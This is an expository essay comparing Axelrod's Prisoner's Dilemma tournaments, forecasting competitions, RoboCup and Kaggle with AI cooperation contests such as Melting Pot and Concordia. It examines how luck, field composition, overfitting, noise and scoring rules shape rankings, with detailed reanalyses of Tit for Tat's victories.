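# What strategy tournaments and forecasting competitions teach about designing AI cooperation contests

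## What do these contests have in common, and what should a ranking tell us?

An AI cooperation contest ranks software agents by how well they achieve mutual gains with other agents. People write or train the agents and submit them by a deadline, and the organisers place each one among partners it has not encountered before. Researchers have held such contests only since 2023. Contests that rank programs, forecasts or robots are much older, and their organisers have already faced most of the same difficulties. Four traditions are similar enough to compare: tournaments of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, forecasting tournaments, the robot football competition RoboCup, and the data-science competitions on the website Kaggle. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI competition as one in which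 independent teams attempt the same task in parallel, within a fixed period, and an objective scoring function ranks the results. All four traditions roughly fit this definition.

### Five kinds of contest

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, who each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs to the player choosing the row are these:

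| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more in either column, 5 points against 3 or 1 against 0. But two players who both defect get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the general conditions. The payoffs must keep this order (5 > 3 > 1 > 0 here), and twice the payoff for mutual cooperation must exceed the sum of the two unequal payoffs (6 against 5 here). Without the second condition, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other, which with these numbers earns each an average of only 2.5 points a round. In the iterated version, the same pair plays many rounds, so a player can respond to a defection in a later round, and even a selfish player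 can do better by cooperating.

Robert Axelrod ran the two best-known tournaments of this game in the 1980s. Academics and readers of computer-hobbyist magazines sent in programs that chose each move based on the history of the match. In a round-robin, each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time. Axelrod ranked the programs by average payoff. Entrants could not see the rival programs, and in the second tournament they did not know how long a match would last, so nobody could plan a safe defection for the final round. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both times. Researchers still use the round-robin format. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a tournament of this kind with 75 strategies and the same four payoffs.

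In a forecasting tournament, entrants submit probabilities, which are scored against what later happens. The organisers don't have to keep the answers secret, because nobody knows them yet. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to compete in such a tournament. One question from September 2011, quoted in *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, was who would be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the official measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 therefore scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the lowest total wins.

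RoboCup entrants bring football-playing robots and the software that runs them, and play against other teams' robots. The first event, in Nagoya in 1997, drew 40 teams. Their stated aim, according to Smithsonian Magazine, was for autonomous humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup winners under FIFA's rules by mid-century. Teams cannot know how their opponents will play, but the rules are public. The organisers keep revising them, and AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) discusses the latest changes with a trustee. At the 2026 event in Incheon, teams using one Beijing company's robots won all three humanoid divisions, according to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* (2026). We cannot tell from the trophies alone how much of that was due to the hardware and how much to the teams' own programming.

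Kaggle, founded in 2010, hosts prediction contests. The organisers publish a set of examples with answers, the training data, and withhold the answers to a second set, the test data. Entrants submit predictions or the code that makes them. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows scores on one part of the test data. A private leaderboard, computed on the rest, stays hidden until the deadline and decides the prizes. Bönisch and Losaria (2025) point out in *Kaggle Chronicles* that an entrant could lead the public leaderboard for a month and still finish last.

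Cooperation contests involve mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller may both prefer a sale to no sale but disagree about the price. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also mixed-motive, but a football match is not, because one side's win is the other's loss. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) add in *Melting Pot Contest* that selfishness or other obstacles make the gains from cooperation hard to reach in such settings.

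There have been two main contests of this kind. In the Melting Pot contest of 2023, entrants used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train populations of agents for four small game worlds. In the Concordia contest of 2024, entrants wrote code around a language model, and their agents haggled, planned strikes and negotiated alliances in text. Every Concordia team had to use the same model. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that this stopped richer teams from buying an advantage. The humanoid leagues in Incheon apparently had no such safeguard.

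Both contests use terms defined in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022). The substrate is the rules and setting of a scenario, apart from the agents in it. The focal agents are the submitted ones, whose scores count, and the organisers supply the background agents. Focal agents are the majority of the group in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. The difference matters because one agent that overuses a shared resource may do no harm, while many copies of it may exhaust the resource. Under the rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's public call for entries, *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023), the average return per focal agent across both modes decided the rank.

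Entrants in both contests could practise on public scenarios, but the final ranking came from held-out scenarios, which entrants could not see while building their entries. Melting Pot had 22 public scenarios and 51 held-out ones. Its entrants knew the four worlds thoroughly, but did not know which other players would be in them or how many. In Concordia, the settings were also different in the held-out scenarios.

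### A ranking as an estimate

A forecaster's Brier score or a Kaggle entrant's error rate is the same whoever else enters. In the other three kinds of contest, the score depends on the field, meaning the entrants and organisers' programs that an entrant meets. In every case, people who read a ranking usually want to know who would do best over a wider range of situations and partners, of which the contest is only a sample.

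In *Competitions in AI*, Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023) treat a contest's test problems as one draw from an underlying distribution and ask whether other draws would give the same ranking. Trivedi and colleagues define an entrant's cooperative intelligence as its average return over a distribution of scenarios. The choice of that distribution can determine the result.

Take two invented entrants in a repeated game where partners are either reciprocators, who return cooperation, or defectors, who never cooperate. Entrant A is trusting and earns 3.0 points a round with reciprocators but only 0.5 with defectors. Entrant B is warier and earns 2.6 and 1.2. If a share *p* of the partners reciprocate, the expected scores are:

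- A: 3.0*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)
- B: 2.6*p* + 1.2(1 − *p*)

Program A leads B by 2.50 to 2.32 when 80% of partners reciprocate, but B leads by 1.90 to 1.75 when half do. They tie when *p*, the share of partners that reciprocate, is 7/11, or about 64%. Both rankings are correct for their own mix of partners, so we can't say which program is the better cooperator without specifying the mix.

### Four ways a ranking can mislead

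Luck is the simplest reason a ranking can be wrong. Suppose half of all possible partners reciprocate, which makes B the better entrant, and the organisers match both entrants with the same ten partners, drawn at random. A still comes first if seven or more of the ten reciprocate, which happens about 17% of the time. With fifty partners, A comes first only about 3% of the time.

Rankings in real contests can be far more fragile than that. Fawcett and colleagues took the main track of the 2016 SAT Competition, where programs look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and drew 10,000 new test sets from the existing results, allowing repeats. The official winner came first in only 38% of them, and 16 of the 29 entrants came first at least once. The entrants were very similar in strength, and luck affects a ranking most when entrants are this close. They also found that removing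 any single category of image did not change the ranking in an image-recognition track with four well-separated entrants.

An unrepresentative field biases a ranking even when luck plays no part. If 80% of a contest's partners reciprocate but only half of those outside it do, playing more matches will make the organisers more certain of the wrong winner. Knight and colleagues say that many researchers have tested new Prisoner's Dilemma strategies against small, unrepresentative sets of opponents and have drawn biased conclusions as a result. Their reruns suggest that even Axelrod's field was unusually favourable to Tit for Tat.

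Organisers supply part of the field, and they also set the payoffs, the length of matches, the amount of noise (a small chance that a player's intended move is reversed) and the way scores become ranks. If they ranked A and B by their worst result instead of their average, B would win in any field that contained both kinds of partner. Small decisions can also change a ranking. When Fawcett and colleagues removed just one of the SAT track's 500 test problems at a time, 164 of the removals altered the ranking somewhere, and 36 of those changed the order of the top three. Entry rules matter too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) finds that a public ranking of chatbots favoured large companies by letting them test many versions and put forward the best.

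Entrants can also overfit, which means tuning an entry to features of the test that will not recur outside it. This can happen without dishonesty when entrants submit, look at the score, adjust and submit again. *The Ladder* (2015) describes how this feedback makes the entry depend on the data meant to evaluate it. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) calls the deliberate version "benchmark hacking", which means improving the score by trial and error without solving the underlying problem.

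Bönisch and Losaria describe overfitting in M5, a Kaggle contest to forecast Walmart's sales. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because that fit the recent trend in the public period. The trend broke in the hidden period, and those teams dropped in the rankings. Agents can also overfit to the partners they train with. Agapiou and colleagues warn that agents trained together may only get better at dealing with one another, which helps little when they meet unfamiliar agents.

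*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public with final rankings across Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Overfitting may have been worse in Concordia, where several entrants reported much lower scores on the hidden scenarios. Hiding scenarios only guards against tuning, so A still wins if the hidden partners come from the same lopsided mix as the public ones.

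### Three senses in which a ranking can hold

People who call a result "robust" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A ranking holds on a rerun if the same entrants, under the same rules, finish in much the same order with new random numbers or newly drawn test cases from the same source. Resampling the SAT results was a check of this kind. Such a check can detect luck but very little else. With enough matches, A would win every rerun of a contest in which 80% of partners reciprocate, but those wins would not show how A would rank with a different mix of partners.

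A ranking holds for new opponents or scenarios if the order stays the same when the test changes substantially. Sculley and colleagues distinguish between new examples from a familiar source and tasks that are entirely novel to the system. They report that image-recognition models kept nearly the same order on new test images, which is the first kind of test, but argue that today's generative models need the second, harder kind. The cooperation contests fall somewhere in between. Trivedi and colleagues built their held-out scenarios to resemble the public ones in the respects that mattered, and Smith and colleagues varied the time, the place and the number of players within the same five substrates. A good result in these contests is evidence of how an entrant will do with new partners in known kinds of situation, but much weaker evidence of how it will do in kinds that no entrant had practised.

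The third sense is that the ranking holds when people use the entries outside the contest. Not every organiser needs this; some Kaggle hosts only want one problem solved once. Forecasting tournaments come close to it because their questions concern real events. Kaggle came close in a contest for the trading firm Optiver, where the organisers closed submissions and then scored the models on real closing prices of Nasdaq stocks as they came in. Bönisch and Losaria show that public scores in that contest approached perfection while scores on live prices improved only slightly. Cooperation contests are furthest from it, because their organisers hope for agents that can work with people and other machines in general. Smith and colleagues caution that Concordia's 14 held-out scenarios cover only a small part of the situations such agents may meet, and that all of them are in text.

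## Did Tit for Tat win on merit or because of who else entered?

Tit for Tat's two victories became the best-known evidence about how to get on with self-interested partners. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) presented the first tournament as a "primer" on playing the game well. A primer should apply beyond one contest, so it matters whether Tit for Tat would also have beaten other sets of entrants. Researchers have since rerun the second tournament with its original code and varied the entrants in millions of ways.

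### The two tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited game theorists from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology, and received 14 programs. Every match lasted exactly 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the round-robin five times. Two programs that always cooperated would each earn 600 points in a match, and two that always defected would each earn 200. Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504.5 points, and the runner-up averaged 500.4.

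In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few moves. The eight nice programs took the top eight places. The lowest of them averaged 472 points, compared with 401 for the best of the other programs. Nice programs earned about 600 points from one another, so their order depended on how they scored against the rest.

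Leslie Downing's program had an unusually large effect on that order. It estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after it cooperated and after it defected, then chose the move with the higher expected long-run score. It initially treated partners as unresponsive, so it always defected on the first two moves. Tit for Tat's replies raised its estimate of what cooperation would earn, and Tit for Tat scored 597 points against it. Rudy Nydegger's program, which finished third overall, scored only 158. Axelrod called Downing's program a "kingmaker". If we remove it from the published table of match scores and average the remaining scores again, Nydegger's entry comes first with 509 points and Tit for Tat second with 498.

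Axelrod also found three programs that would have won if anyone had entered them. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. It was the sample program in the instructions to entrants, and it would have averaged 532 points.

The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, and the random program brought the field to 63. All the entrants had received a report on the first tournament. Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, ranging from 63 to 308 moves, and used the same five for every pair. Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat again, and it won again. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats, which came 24th. The new field contained programs that could exploit it, such as Tester, which defects on the first move to check whether its partner retaliates. If the partner does, Tester goes back to cooperating and plays Tit for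 Tat for the rest of the match. If not, it soon starts defecting on every other move. It never defects twice in a row, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliates. Tester finished only 46th, but it greatly lowered the scores of lenient programs.

Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to four traits. It was nice, it retaliated at once, it forgave (it went back to cooperating as soon as its partner did), and it was clear enough for a partner to work out. The book turned these into advice for players: don't envy the other player's score, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. The advice about envy fits how Tit for Tat won. It can never outscore its partner in a match, because it never defects more often than the partner does, so it won the tournament by scoring well in many matches.

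Axelrod knew that the field mattered, and proved that no strategy is best against every possible partner if the future matters enough. The book also reports two checks. In the first, Axelrod recalculated the results of the second tournament six times, each time giving extra weight to a different part of the field. Tit for Tat won five of the six and came second in the other, behind a program that had finished 49th in the actual tournament. The second check simulated a thousand future rounds in which successful programs became more common and unsuccessful ones rarer. Tit for Tat led throughout. Harrington, the only program in the original top fifteen that was not nice, did well at first and then died out as the programs it exploited disappeared. Both checks are useful, but they only change the proportions of the same 63 programs, so they don't show how Tit for Tat would fare against a kind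 of opponent that nobody had entered.

### Running the tournaments again

The code for the first tournament has not survived, but volunteers have rebuilt the programs from Axelrod's published descriptions. *Running Axelrod's First Tournament*, a tutorial for the open-source strategy library Axelrod-Python, reports that Tit for Tat typically does not win when the rebuilt programs play. Three sample runs with different random numbers produce three different winners, one of them Tit for Tat. The top six programs score so similarly that Axelrod's five repetitions may have been too few to separate them. Some of the descriptions are vague, so the rebuilt programs may not behave like the originals, and the reruns are fairly weak evidence against Tit for Tat's first victory.

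The evidence on the second tournament is much better, because the entrants' Fortran programs survive. Knight and colleagues made the minimal changes needed to run them on modern machines and connected them to the same library. They had to infer one of the five match lengths, 156 moves, because Axelrod's original article listed only four. The 1984 book lists all five and confirms their inference. They then ran the whole tournament 25,000 times.

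Tit for Tat won about 63% of the reruns. An entry by Otto Borufsen of Norway, which the researchers call k42r, won about 31%, and seven other programs won the rest. Borufsen's program had come third in the original tournament and attracted little attention. It mostly plays like Tit for Tat but has extra rules for escaping from runs of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 moves, it checks whether its partner looks random or very uncooperative, and if so, starts defecting.

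Tit for Tat was the best program of those entered, with an average of 2.878 points a move compared with 2.861 for k42r. But Axelrod ran the tournament only once, and with other random numbers there was more than a one-in-three chance that a different program would have won. Even so, Tit for Tat held first place far more reliably than the official winner of the SAT Competition did under resampling.

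The rest of the order also held fairly well. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, most of them by one to three places. The biggest surprise was that the original runner-up, Danny Champion's program, fell to twelfth. It cooperates for ten moves and copies its partner for the next fifteen. After that it defects with a certain probability, but only if the partner has just defected and has cooperated less than 60% of the time. Knight and colleagues found that the code never reset its count of the partner's cooperative moves when a new match began. A count left over from an earlier match would make the next partner look more cooperative than it was.

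They corrected the bug before running the tournament and can't tell whether it affected the result in 1980. The bug would have done no harm if Axelrod had run each match separately. Luck alone is unlikely to explain Champion's second place, since the corrected program outscored the new second- and third-placed entries in only one of the 25,000 reruns. But Champion's drop in rank exaggerates its drop in score, because only 0.035 points a move separate third place from twelfth.

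### How varied were the 63 programs?

Axelrod looked for a small set of opponents that could stand in for the whole field, and found five. An entrant's average score over all its matches came very close to this sum, where each name stands for the entrant's score against that program:

0.795 + 0.202 × S6 + 0.198 × Reversed State Transition + 0.110 × Ruler + 0.086 × Tranquilizer + 0.072 × Tester

The formula accounted for 97.9% of the variation in average scores. When Knight and colleagues fitted the same five predictors to their own results, they got 95.7%. They also tried smaller and larger sets, and using more than five predictors improved the fit only a little.

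A program's results against five of the 63 entries were a good guide to its results against the other 58, so many of the entries must have tested much the same abilities. This is not surprising, since many people had set out to improve on Tit for Tat or to get along with programs like it. Programs also cooperated on 75% of moves across all matches, and only those near the bottom of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. A contest with 63 entrants can therefore be a much narrower test than it appears, and adding more entrants of the same kinds would make it little broader.

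The formula is less useful for deciding who should have come first. It works well partly because the field included some very weak programs, whose low scores are easy to predict. Tit for Tat and k42r were only 0.017 points a move apart, and a formula that leaves even 2% of the variation unexplained may not be precise enough to rank them.

### Adding new opponents

The library contained 209 strategies that had not been in Axelrod's tournament. Knight and colleagues worked out what would have happened if each possible combination of one to four of these had also entered, nearly 79 million combinations in all.

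| Strategies added | Combinations | Tit for Tat wins | k42r wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% |

The 84.7% and the 63% from the reruns come from different methods, so the gap between them does not show that an extra entrant helps Tit for Tat. The reruns changed the random numbers, while these calculations changed the field and reused one large set of matches, each repeated 250 times. The recovery with four additions is odd, because each newcomer ought to dilute the original field a little more, and Knight and colleagues do not explain it. Tit for Tat remained the most likely winner in every row, and the newcomers almost never won.

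These changes were small, since four newcomers make up only 6% of a field of 67. Knight and colleagues also added opponents from a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012 to test "zero-determinant" strategies, which let a player force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. Some are extortionate, meaning they secure the larger share of any gains, and others are generous. In the combined tournament, a generous one came first with 2.834 points a move, followed by k42r with 2.825. Generous Tit for Tat, which lets some defections go unpunished, came third, and Tit for Tat itself came fourth with 2.812. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking. A modest number of well-chosen opponents was therefore enough to move Tit for Tat out of first place, even in a field that still cooperated on about 73% of moves.

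Knight and colleagues then ran a single tournament with all 272 strategies, the 63 original programs and the 209 newer ones. The best original program, k42r, came 16th. Most of the programs above it were trained by computer rather than designed by people. They cooperated with other strong programs and took advantage of weak ones, which Tit for Tat never does.

### What a single mistake does

Axelrod's players never made a mistake in carrying out a move. Noise exposes a weakness in Tit for Tat that we can work out by hand. Suppose that two copies, A and B, are cooperating when A's move in round 3 flips by accident (C is cooperation and D is defection):

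| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | **D** | C | D | C |
| B's move | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| A's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In round 4, B copies A's accidental defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 5 and in every round after that. Each alternates between earning 5 points and 0, an average of 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

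A second slip breaks the pattern. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect and earn 1 point a round until there is another slip. The two outcomes are equally likely. Over a very long match, the pair would spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half alternating and a quarter in mutual defection, averaging 2.25 points a round however rare the slips are. In a match of 151 rounds, the average length in Axelrod's second tournament, the expected average with 1% noise is about 2.52.

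The same thing happened in the first tournament without any noise. A program called Joss played like Tit for Tat but defected 10% of the time when Tit for Tat would have cooperated. In the match Axelrod prints between the two, Joss's first unprovoked defection, on the sixth move, set off alternating defections. Another on the 25th locked both programs into mutual defection for the rest of the match. They finished with 236 and 241 points, while steady cooperation would have given them 600 each.

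More forgiving strategies avoid most of this. Tit for Two Tats ignores an isolated slip. A version of Generous Tit for Tat that randomly forgives a third of defections ends the alternation after about three rounds on average. Both lose points through their leniency against an exploiter like Tester.

When Knight and colleagues added 1% noise to the original 63 programs, Tit for Tat lost its lead. The rankings changed substantially, the cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and k42r finished tenth, still ahead of Tit for Tat. The winner cooperated on 61% of moves, slightly less than the field, while Tit for Tat cooperated on 70%. Knight and colleagues note that this is not an entirely fair test of the 1980 entries, whose programmers would probably have planned for mistakes if the rules had included them.

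Axelrod had tried something similar with the first tournament's programs, giving each player a 1% chance of misreading the other's move, and Tit for Tat still came first. A misread move affects Tit for Tat the same way a slip does, because Tit for Tat copies the wrong move in the next round. The difference probably lies in the field, since a strategy can win despite a weakness if its rivals have the same weakness more severely. Many programs in the first tournament were even less forgiving than Tit for Tat, so they were less likely to return to cooperation after a mistake.

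Noise also helped the best original entry compete with newer programs. In the 272-strategy tournament, it rose from 16th place to 5th when Knight and colleagues added 1% noise, and to 3rd with 5%. Some of the more elaborate 1980 programs apparently had safeguards that were of little use in their first tournament, which had no noise and a cooperative field.

### Are the new champions fitted to their field too?

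Most of the top programs in the 272-strategy tournament come from Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. They started with general templates that could represent a huge number of strategies, and used a computer to search for good ones.

The simplest template is a lookup table. The most successful version uses the partner's first two moves, the partner's last two moves, and the player's own last two. Each of these six moves can be C or D, which gives 64 possible situations, and the table lists a move for each. To fill in the table, Harper and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm. By default, it started with 40 candidate tables and played each one many times against a collection of opponents. It kept the ten best, made altered and recombined copies to bring the number back to 40, and repeated this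 for 500 generations. They trained small neural networks and finite state machines the same way. A finite state machine switches between a limited number of internal states according to the partner's last move. For tables that listed probabilities instead of fixed moves, they used a different search method, particle swarm optimisation.

They then held a tournament of 176 strategies and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top eleven places, and Tit for Tat did not win once. The best of them were nice in Axelrod's sense, meaning that they did not defect first. They cooperated fully with other strong strategies but were quick to punish weaker ones that tried defecting.

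However, Harper and colleagues had trained these strategies against a subset of the opponents they would meet in the tournament, which gave them an advantage. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents, and that the leading programs sometimes change places as the library grows.

Two later tests help show how much this matters. The 272-strategy tournament added Axelrod's original programs, most of which had apparently played no part in the training. The lookup table still came first, with 2.802 points a move, so what it had learned carried over to at least some new opponents. But with 5% noise, the same table dropped out of the top fifteen. Harper and colleagues suggest that a table based on the last two rounds cannot easily distinguish an accident from a deliberate defection. The winner with 5% noise was DBS, a strategy humans designed for noisy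 games, which had come twelfth without noise.

Strategies trained with noise held up better across different types of tournament. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in four types of tournament, with or without noise and with fixed or random match lengths. One finite state machine trained with 5% noise ranked among the top four in every type. They also found that some strategies trained under narrow conditions had overfitted to them. So the new champions are also fitted to the other entrants, but those trained under a wider range of conditions depend on them less.

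### Do Axelrod's lessons survive?

Glynatsi and colleagues also asked what winners have in common. For each of about 11,400 trials, they picked a random number of strategies, from 3 to all 195, and ran one tournament of each type. Their main analysis leaves out tournaments with more than 10% noise or very short random matches. No strategy did well everywhere, but they drew up five pieces of advice, four of which revise Axelrod's.

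| Axelrod | Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious | Be a little envious |
| Don't be the first to defect | Be nice if there is no noise or matches are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches, and be generous when there is noise |
| Don't be too clever | Cleverness can pay |
| – | Adapt to the field, including how much it cooperates |

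The advice to be clever has the strongest support, since elaborate strategies filled most of the top places. The advice to be a little envious, meaning to take more than the partner where possible, fits what Harper and colleagues saw when trained programs met weak ones. But extortionate strategies did poorly, because they tried to exploit everyone and could not settle into cooperation with strong partners.

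The evidence for generosity is less clear. Across all strategies, those that more often cooperated after a partner's defection tended to finish lower, even in noisy tournaments. Yet many of the winners did so about half the time, while Tit for Tat never does. The two findings are compatible if some forgiveness helps and too much hurts, but then the right amount depends on how many exploiters enter. Axelrod drew much the same conclusion from Tit for Two Tats, which would have won one of his tournaments but finished well down in the other.

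The last piece of advice rests on the finding that, in most types of tournament, winners cooperated about as often as the field average. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this could explain Tit for Tat's early success, because a program that copies its partners will end up near the average. The reproduction of the second tournament does not support this very well, since Tit for Tat cooperated on 92% of moves while the field averaged 75%. Tit for Tat matches how its partners behave towards it, and they cooperated with it much more than with one another. This seems to fit Axelrod's explanation better, that a clear and prompt response draws cooperation out of the partner.

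### What can be said for Tit for Tat

Tit for Tat's defenders can fairly reply that it is very hard to beat in fields like the original. It won most of the reruns and most of the tournaments with up to four added entrants, and its lead grew in Axelrod's simulated future rounds. In a blog post about the work, Knight and colleagues accept these results but argue that Tit for Tat kept winning because the field suited it so well, and that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake." The combined tournament with Stewart and Plotkin's strategies favours their interpretation, since Tit for Tat came fourth even though the field was still largely Axelrod's. Reanalyses of the first tournament suggest that the format and scoring also helped Tit for Tat.

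The larger tournaments are not a neutral measure of merit either, because the library holds whatever its contributors chose to write. The 176 strategies that Harper and colleagues used include five that cooperate at random at different fixed rates, three named after the constants π, e and φ, and many close variants of one another. Few people would enter a random program in the hope of winning, yet a strategy that exploits such programs gains points from each of them. In Axelrod's simulation, Harrington lost its place once the strategies it exploited had gone. The trained strategies might hold up better because they also cooperate with strong partners, but we can't tell how much better from a ranking based on the whole library.

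However, a field like Axelrod's is unlikely to form again by itself. Anyone who enters a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament today can download the library, Tit for Tat included, and train a program against it. In 2004 and 2005, some entrants outscored Tit for Tat another way, by submitting teams of programs that worked together.

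## How much do the organisers' choices decide who wins?

Entrants write the programs, but the organiser decides who plays whom, what counts as success and how much each outcome is worth. For the first tournament, Axelrod chose a single round-robin, a ranking by total points and the conventional payoffs. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, object that Axelrod never justified these choices, and argue that others would have been just as reasonable. They recalculated the results under some of the alternatives. (Amnon Rapoport, the article's first author, is not the Anatol Rapoport who entered Tit for Tat, but did co-write the program that finished sixth.)

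### A group stage and a final

Many sports tournaments have a group stage followed by a final. Rapoport and colleagues applied this format to Axelrod's 15 programs, including the random one, using his published match scores. They divided the programs into three groups of five, and the top scorer in each group went on to a three-way final. They repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions, treating the groups as numbered.

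Tit for Tat reached the final in 42.1% of these events, slightly more often than any other program, but won only 11.0% of them. The original runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, won 30.0%. William Stein and Amnon Rapoport's program won 24.8%.

The finalists were usually nice programs, which earn about 600 points from one another, so a few points decided most finals. The match scores are consistent with the two most successful programs winning by defecting on the last two of the 200 moves. Against Tit for Tat, the defector earns 5 points on move 199 and Tit for Tat earns 0. Tit for Tat retaliates on move 200, each earns 1, and the match ends 600 to 595. Programs could do this only because Axelrod had announced the length of the matches, so the effect of one design choice depended on another.

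When Rapoport and colleagues held a round-robin among only the eight nice programs, Stein and Rapoport's program came first and Tit for Tat tied near the bottom. But their published scores were only four points apart, at 4,794 and 4,790. The new format changed the winner easily because it removed most of the matches in which the nice programs' results differed.

### The kingmakers

Those matches were mainly against two programs that Axelrod called kingmakers, because they finished well down the table but largely determined the order of the eight programs above them. One was Downing's and the other was James Graaskamp's. According to Axelrod, Graaskamp's program played Tit for Tat for 50 moves, defected once and checked how its partner responded. If the partner appeared to be playing Tit for Tat, the program went back to Tit for Tat. With most other partners, it defected at random intervals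 from then on.

The table gives each nice program's score against the two kingmakers. The last two columns show its average over the whole tournament and the average we calculated without the two kingmakers.

| Program | Against Downing | Against Graaskamp | Average | Average without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 597 | 597 | 504 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 601 | 310 | 500 | 507 |
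| Nydegger | 158 | 433 | 486 | 515 |
| Grofman | 309 | 376 | 482 | 504 |
| Shubik | 271 | 348 | 481 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 200 | 319 | 478 | 511 |
| Friedman | 207 | 307 | 473 | 507 |
| Davis | 194 | 307 | 472 | 506 |

Without the two kingmakers, Tit for Tat falls from first place to eighth. This test is harsh because it removes the programs that helped Tit for Tat most. Tit for Tat was also the only program that cooperated successfully with both, and cooperating with difficult partners is a real skill. But the skill counted for so much because two people happened to enter programs of this kind, and one of them had written code to recognise Tit for Tat. Nobody had decided to give it that much weight. In a cooperation contest, the organisers write many of the partners, so they can create kingmakers by accident.

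### Points, wins and payoffs

Rapoport and colleagues also counted how many matches each program won, in the sense of outscoring its partner. They point out that football leagues do not rank teams by the total number of goals they score. Tit for Tat can never outscore a partner, so it drops from first to last. Joss, twelfth on points, comes first with 12 wins out of 14. (The article's text credits those 12 wins to another program, Scott Feld's, but the match scores show that they were Joss's.)

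A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The rank correlation between points and wins was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from no relation with only 15 programs. In a noisy 2004 tournament with 223 programs, it was −0.45.

Points still seem the better measure for what Axelrod wanted to know. No opponent can outscore a program that always defects in a match between the two, so ranking by wins would reward behaviour that leaves both players worse off. The rules also told entrants to maximise their points, and some would presumably have written different programs if wins had counted. A more serious complaint is that Axelrod never said what "effective" play meant. Rapoport and colleagues note that it could mean a high payoff for oneself, a high joint payoff, a large margin over the partner or reaching a target.

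Tideman and Chieruzzi's program did well under three ways of judging the entries. It came second on both points and wins, and it won the two-stage event more often than any other program. Knight and colleagues list an entry by the same pair as ninth of 63 in the second tournament. Someone who wanted a program whose success did not depend on Axelrod's choices might reasonably have picked theirs over Tit for Tat.

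Rapoport and colleagues cite experiments from the 1960s in which people played seven versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs and cooperated between 26.8% and 77.4% of the time, depending on the version. In the version with the least cooperation, a lone defector gained 50 points and the partner lost 50, while each player gained 1 for mutual cooperation and lost 1 for mutual defection. They suspect that Tit for Tat would not win a tournament with even more extreme payoffs, but they did not test this.

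The ending described above shows why. After 198 rounds of cooperation and the same last two moves, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have 198 + 50 − 1 = 247 points, and Tit for Tat would have 198 − 50 − 1 = 147. The gap would be 100 points, compared with 5 under Axelrod's payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues also cite a large set of simulations by Tobias Kretz, in which different payoffs produced different winners. That supports their general point, but nobody can rerun Axelrod's first tournament exactly with new payoffs, because the programs have not survived.

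### What the entrants had read

Organisers also influence a contest by explaining the results of the previous one. The report that Axelrod sent to the second tournament's entrants included the full table of scores from the first, along with concepts such as niceness and forgiveness. Knight and colleagues partly attribute the second tournament's 75% cooperation rate to this report, because many entrants designed their programs around it. According to Axelrod's book, most entrants to the first tournament had also read about a preliminary one, in which Tit for Tat came second. This probably explains why Graaskamp's program checked for Tit for Tat.

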